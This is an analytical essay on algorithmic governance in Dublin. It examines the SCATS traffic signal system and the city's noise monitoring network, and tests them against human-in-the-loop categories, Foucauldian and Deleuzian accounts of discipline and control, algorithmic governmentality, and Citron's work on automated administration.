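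The plan says the council uses its monitoring data to prepare noise plans and make better environmental decisions. But for resurfacing, one of the main practical measures, the criteria it names are road condition, road safety and public enquiries. Engineers consider a quieter type of asphalt when noise is a concern. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency rated the city's progress report for 2024 "Excellent" in a review of councils' progress (EPA, 2025), but a good progress report doesn't show that any particular street became quieter.

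### Strand Road

The network has changed little in size since 2016. The current plan lists 15 monitoring stations in the city. In 2019 the council launched a joint website for air and noise data, and Dublin City Council's *Noise and Air Quality Monitoring API DCC* (2022) opened Sonitus readings to software developers.

In November 2026, The Irish Times used the local authorities' live data to compare noise levels across Dublin in *Sandymount's Strand Road the noisiest place in Dublin city* (2026). Strand Road, a coastal route towards Dublin Port, had the highest recorded hourly average, at 70.3 decibels. In a companion report, *Is it the airport or the M50?* (2026), residents said they could feel the vibration inside their houses.

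The data don't fully support the headline, because the ranking covers only places with monitors. Dublin City Council's *Near Real-time Noise Monitoring in Dublin City* explains that the council avoids putting monitors at the kerb beside heavy traffic so that no single source dominates. The modelled maps in The Irish Times' *Dublin ‘noise maps’* (2023) showed levels above 75 decibels along much of the M50 motorway. Maps and live readings may use different averages, so the comparison is rough, but some places are probably louder than Strand Road.

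The council had known about the problem for years. In 2022, the monitor on Strand Road already had the highest readings of the council's 15, according to The Irish Times' *Residents threaten legal action over Sandymount’s Strand Road* (2022). Residents quoted those readings in a letter to the council and pointed out that it had promised "priority action" in its noise policy where levels passed the thresholds. They threatened to sue if the council restored unrestricted two-way traffic after water main works.

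The council did plan to act on Strand Road's traffic, but there is no clear evidence that the sound readings prompted it. The Irish Times' *HGV ban for Strand Road in Dublin suburb Sandymount* reports plans for a round-the-clock ban on large lorries, after a study found that none of those using the road had the required permit. The council also planned speed ramps because about 1,800 vehicles a day were breaking the speed limit. Both measures could reduce noise, and experience on the quays suggests a lorry ban would work better with the ramps.

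So far, the readings seem to have been most useful to people outside the council's noise unit. Residents used them to hold the council to its policy, and a councillor in neighbouring South Dublin did much the same in January 2026. South Dublin County Council's *Meeting of Lucan / Palmerstown / North Clondalkin Area Committee* (2026) records a motion in which the councillor cited consistently high levels at the Lucan monitor and asked what the county council planned to do about them, and by when.

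## Who governs when algorithms set the rhythm

Coletta and Kitchin classify algorhythmic governance by how far a system adapts, how soon it acts and what part people play, and Dublin's two systems differ on all three. SCATS retimes the lights within minutes while operators watch and can step in, so humans are on the loop. The sound network stays the same until somebody upgrades it. Officials take any action on its readings, sometimes years later, so Coletta and Kitchin describe the human as "very much in the loop".

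The loop terms come from the debate about autonomous weapons. Coletta and Kitchin took them from *Losing Humanity*, a report Bonnie Docherty wrote for Human Rights Watch in 2012. The most important decision with a weapon is whether to fire, and it is fairly clear what it means for a person to make that decision, veto it or play no part in it. The terms fit a city system less well because it involves many decisions of different kinds.

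### Where the loop categories break down

People in Dublin's control room are on the loop for some decisions but not others. Operators leave routine changes of split to the software, though they could intervene, and during an incident they may take over. They cannot override the safety minimums, which SCATS enforces. "On the loop" describes the operator's job reasonably well, but it leaves out the colleagues who set those minimums and decide which traffic movements may run together.

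Dublin's sound network fits the term "human-in-the-loop" less well. *Urban informatics, governmentality and the logics of urban control* (Kitchin, Coletta and McArdle, 2017), a companion paper written for a book on control rooms, describes a human-in-the-loop system as one whose algorithms identify problems and suggest solutions, while a person makes the key decisions. The sound software checks for unusual readings, but it doesn't suggest solutions, such as banning lorries or laying quieter asphalt. It supplies evidence that officials may or may not use.

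Coletta and Kitchin call the version with humans off the loop "the most obvious third form" and give three brief examples: automated fines, changes to phases and cycles, and killing by military drones. The second is odd because SCATS changes phases and cycles, and they have just classed SCATS as on the loop. The third is also odd because armed drones in 2016 generally had human crews who decided when to fire. That leaves the fines, about which they give no details.

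Another problem is that the two cases differ in every respect, so nobody can tell from them which difference matters. Other combinations are easy to find. A traffic light on a fixed timer acts at once and needs no operator, but it doesn't adapt. A computer-generated fine might arrive weeks after the offence without anyone having looked at it.

Dodge and Kitchin earlier used "automated management" for software that regulates people and things without a person deciding each case. Coletta and Kitchin apply the term to SCATS, though they note that a controller can intervene. It seems the more useful description because it covers the routine adjustments, which make up nearly all of what the software does.

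Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) separates fully automated government systems from three kinds of mixed system. The first kind makes decisions that people can appeal later, the second needs an official's judgement before a decision is made, and the third only advises the public. Dublin's bus arrival signs and traffic news come close to the third kind. Operators can correct SCATS after it acts, but a driver at a red light has nobody to appeal to.

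*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) describes a sliding scale from governance by algorithms, such as a policing platform that decides where patrols go, to governance with algorithms, such as a planning tool that models a policy's effects for human planners to discuss. Dublin's noise maps belong with the planning tools. The scale is problematic because the paper defines algorithmic government as maintaining human oversight but also includes AI agents that operate independently in city infrastructure.

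### From discipline to control

A person with an override button may still have little influence over how a city runs. Foucault's idea of governmentality can broaden the inquiry to what a system requires of people and how it gets them to comply.

Kitchin and colleagues summarise the usual argument, which starts with Foucault's account of how modern institutions such as schools and workplaces relied on discipline. People knew they might be watched, expected punishment if they broke the rules, and gradually learned to check themselves. The monitoring was periodic and rather haphazard because other people had to do it. A line of thought going back to Gilles Deleuze holds that power is now moving from discipline to control, which means continuously adjusting what people can do or are likely to do. Control doesn't require people to know about it or to become better behaved.

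A driver who slows down because of a sign warning of speed cameras is responding to discipline. Suppose instead that engineers time a row of lights so that anyone driving at 40 kilometres an hour meets only greens, and anyone going faster keeps having to stop. Drivers will tend to settle at about 40, even if they have never thought about why. Kitchin and colleagues give the example of a fuel gauge that constantly shows how far the car is travelling on each litre.

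SCATS is an awkward example of a recent shift, though, because Dublin was using it by 1989, three years before Deleuze's essay on control appeared in English. The main changes since then have been in the amount of data and the number of junctions.

Kitchin and colleagues also call SCATS a second-order cybernetic system. They take the term from Krivy, who associates such systems with positive feedback, in which a change reinforces itself. But the basic calculation in SCATS uses negative feedback, as a thermostat does, because it evens out how full the approaches are. Positive feedback could still arise outside the software if extra green time attracted more drivers to a road.

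### The control room and the dashboard

Kitchin and colleagues tested the argument about discipline and control by comparing the traffic control room with the Dublin Dashboard, a website their own project launched in September 2014 with help from the council. Visitors can look up trends, compare Dublin with other cities, see what is happening now, report problems and download the data.

City dashboards can be used to monitor and discipline officials. In Baltimore's CitiStat system, which has run since 1999, city managers meet every week in a room built for the purpose to review each department's figures, set new targets and discipline those who fall short. The Dublin team wanted a site that gave context rather than one used for discipline, and had to negotiate this with the local authority. The question of which approach to take lapsed, partly because the city had no established targets and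 the researchers would have had to impose arbitrary ones.

Kitchin and colleagues argue that the dashboard does not directly discipline or control people, although campaigners and the media can use its data to put pressure on the council. They class it as human-in-the-loop, even though, like the sound network, it suggests no solutions. The control room, by contrast, continuously adjusts the movement of traffic. They conclude that control supplements discipline without replacing it, and that no single governmentality operates in the smart city.

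Comparing a website with a set of traffic lights makes Coletta and Kitchin's claim about variety hard to dispute. The comparison gives weaker support to their claim about discipline, because neither Dublin system, as they describe it, disciplines anyone in particular. Their clearest case of discipline is in Baltimore. They were also partly assessing their own website, and they relied more on its aims and design than on evidence of what its users did.

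An ordinary Dublin junction would have been a better example. A red light is a legal order, and a driver who ignores it risks a penalty. Software controls how long the light stays red and adjusts it without telling the driver. Someone at home checks the bus times and leaves five minutes later than planned, which Kitchin and colleagues call self-regulation. All three affect the same street at the same time, but different bodies are responsible for them. For example, the control room sets the light timings but does not run the red-light cameras.

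Kitchin and colleagues go further and argue that Dublin's smart city projects together reinforce a neoliberal agenda. They point out that Smart Dublin, the four local authorities' joint programme, aims to make the region more competitive through public-private partnerships, and that a civic hacking group, Code for Ireland, met in the offices of Google, Facebook and LinkedIn. This is reasonable evidence about how the city promotes new technology, but it reveals little about the traffic lights, which the council's own staff were configuring long before Smart Dublin existed.

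### Governing without addressing anyone

In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns describe a more radical change. They use the term algorithmic governmentality for governing through correlations in data, without addressing people as subjects who could explain or defend themselves. Coletta and Kitchin's working paper does not cite them or claim that Dublin is an example, but the two accounts are worth comparing because both concern automatic adjustment in real time.

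Rouvroy and Berns divide the process into three stages that in practice run together. Organisations first collect huge amounts of data by default, often before anyone knows what it will be used for. People mostly leave this data behind as traces rather than handing it over, and each trace seems too trivial to object to. Software then searches the data for correlations and generates hypotheses from it, whereas a traditional statistician would start with a hypothesis and test it. Finally, the system matches people with profiles and acts on what they will probably do, for instance by offering or refusing them credit.

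Their example is an airline ticket from Brussels to Pisa. A traveller sees a price of 180 euros, looks at other sites for half an hour, and comes back to a price of 230. The airline's site has matched the traveller with the profile of someone who really needs to fly and will pay more. On a different computer, with a different internet address, the ticket costs 180 euros again. Nobody has forbidden or ordered anything, and the traveller, who doesn't know about the profile, can't dispute it.

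Rouvroy and Berns contrast norms derived from data chiefly with law. A legislature announces a law in advance, and people can argue about it in public or disobey it and risk the penalty. A norm derived from data keeps changing with people's behaviour, and nobody states it. It works by arranging people's surroundings so that disobedience becomes unlikely. In a later interview, *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, Rouvroy (2020) described this as making behaviour "no longer obligatory but necessary".

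SCATS fits part of this account well. It acts on the surroundings and doesn't need to know anything about the people in the cars. Its standard also comes from the traffic, since it judges how full a lane is against the heaviest flow it has detected there. If a phase is too short, the result becomes data for the next calculation, much as Rouvroy and Berns say errors do in the systems they discuss. They also compare algorithmic governmentality to Foucault's idea of security, a kind of power that mainly keeps things moving. The English translation, *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (2013), gives Foucault's examples as "the circulation of people, merchandise, and air", and a traffic control room deals with at least the first two.

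Rouvroy and Berns's account of algorithmic governmentality stops fitting SCATS when it comes to profiling. SCATS doesn't classify drivers or predict where they will go. It doesn't search for unexpected correlations either, since engineers decided beforehand that gaps between vehicles measure how well traffic uses a green light. Its safety limits follow a published national manual. The red light is also the kind of public rule that Rouvroy and Berns say algorithmic governmentality avoids, since drivers know what it means and some disobey it.

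The sound network fits Rouvroy and Berns's account even less. They describe a form of statistics that no longer depends on the average, whereas Dublin's noise policy consists largely of averages and thresholds. The residents of Strand Road could hold the council to those thresholds because it had published them.

Navigation apps are probably a closer match. Coletta and Kitchin mention that Google's app estimates congestion from the movement of Android phones, and that many drivers use navigation systems that reroute them automatically. These drivers produce the data just by carrying a phone, and few of them could say why the app sent them down a particular side street. If enough of them take that street, the loops detect the extra traffic and SCATS gives it more green time. A private company would then influence the council's signals without access to them. Coletta and Kitchin don't trace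 a case of this, and measuring it would require data from both the companies and the council.

Rouvroy also argues that optimisation is the exact opposite of politics, because it preserves the present state of affairs, which favours certain stakeholders. SCATS partly fits this description. When it balances the approaches to a junction, it takes the existing traffic as given and gives more time to the road with more cars. But it optimises within limits that people have argued over. Staff in Dublin chose to keep cycles short at quiet times for pedestrians, and the council later put walking ahead of driving.

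### Cars first, and police later?

Torin Monahan studied traffic control centres in the United States. According to Kitchin and colleagues, he argued in 2007 that the centres look neutral but favour driving over walking, cycling and public transport. In his phrase, the engineers emphasise "pipes" over places, and they try to get as many private vehicles as possible through the pipes. He also warned of control creep, in which a system built to manage traffic gradually becomes a tool for surveillance and policing.

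The basic measurement in Dublin's traffic system favours cars, but bus priority, the short cycles at quiet times and the newer detectors for cyclists work against that bias. Somebody had to decide to add each of these to a calculation that begins with vehicles. Monahan seems to be right that the system starts out favouring cars, but he is less right about the outcome, at least in a city whose staff have spent years adjusting the system.

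Kitchin and colleagues found little evidence that the traffic control room's work had spread into policing. In 2017, the room had no cameras that read number plates, recorded no video and was not responsible for speed or bus-lane cameras, so it couldn't easily have supplied a list of who had driven where. But the Gardaí, the Irish police, had a desk in the room and separate access to the same camera network. They were already using the cameras for policing, though the traffic staff were not.

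Creep is also a change over time, so one description from 2017 can't show whether it was happening. The useful evidence would be a series of decisions about the cameras, such as who gained access, what the cameras could record and how long the recordings were kept.

### When programmers write the rules

Coletta and Kitchin draw on Citron's warning that programmers routinely change rules when they turn them into code, usually without meaning to. Her main evidence comes from Colorado's public benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, its programmers built in more than 900 incorrect rules. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and caseworkers had to enter fictitious data to get round the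 errors.

Software can exclude people even when nobody wrote a wrong rule. Florida required people to apply for benefits online and choose their status from a menu. In 2005 the menu had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, so those relatives couldn't apply, although state law entitled them to. Eligibility workers had no way to override the omission.

People could identify Colorado's errors because they could compare the code with a law. Only a small part of SCATS allows a similar comparison. An auditor could check the minimum green and clearance times at each Dublin junction against the Traffic Signs Manual, which would directly test Citron's warning. Coletta and Kitchin report no such check and give no Dublin example of a rule that changed when it was coded.

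No law prescribes most of the settings. For example, no statute specifies how heavily engineers should weight a road's saturation. Citron also notes that junior officials often make policy in their daily routines when the official rules are unclear, and that software might then automate those routines. This describes Dublin better than her point about mistranslation, because the engineers are making small policies that the software applies thousands of times a day.

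She also suspects that agencies come to prefer policies that are easy to automate. Vehicles are easy to count with a loop of wire, but people waiting at a kerb were hard to count until cameras improved. This may be part of the reason the push button has lasted so long, although Dublin's records are inconclusive.

American law traditionally protects people against bad administration through hearings for those whose cases an agency has decided and public consultation on general rules. Citron argues that automated systems weaken both protections. For traffic signals, a hearing would make no sense for someone who has waited 40 seconds too long at a crossing. Consultation makes more sense, because a signal setting slightly affects everyone who uses the junction.

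A later article, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), argues more broadly that agencies owe their authority to expertise and flexibility, and that they lose both when they automate. It recommends that agencies adopt only tools that strengthen them. Dublin's traffic system seems to meet this standard, since staff configure the junctions themselves, correct the results and can explain the calculation. The council depends more on outside expertise to monitor sound, since a contractor runs the monitors and the database.

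Recent research on cities has moved towards designing the consultation. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on algorithms in public space, examines whether a city should treat them as tools, markets or infrastructure, and what duties follow in each case. It proposes regular checkpoints throughout a system's life. It also proposes that cities record disagreements that remain after consultation and report results for different groups separately, which would suit a junction where pedestrians, bus passengers and drivers on the side road compete for the same ten seconds of signal time.

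Dublin already has part of this, because senior managers meet every two weeks to review the signal settings. The council also publishes the locations of its signals and their traffic counts. If it also published the weights and cycle limits for each junction, with a reason for every change, residents could argue about seconds of green time the way people on Strand Road argue about decibels.
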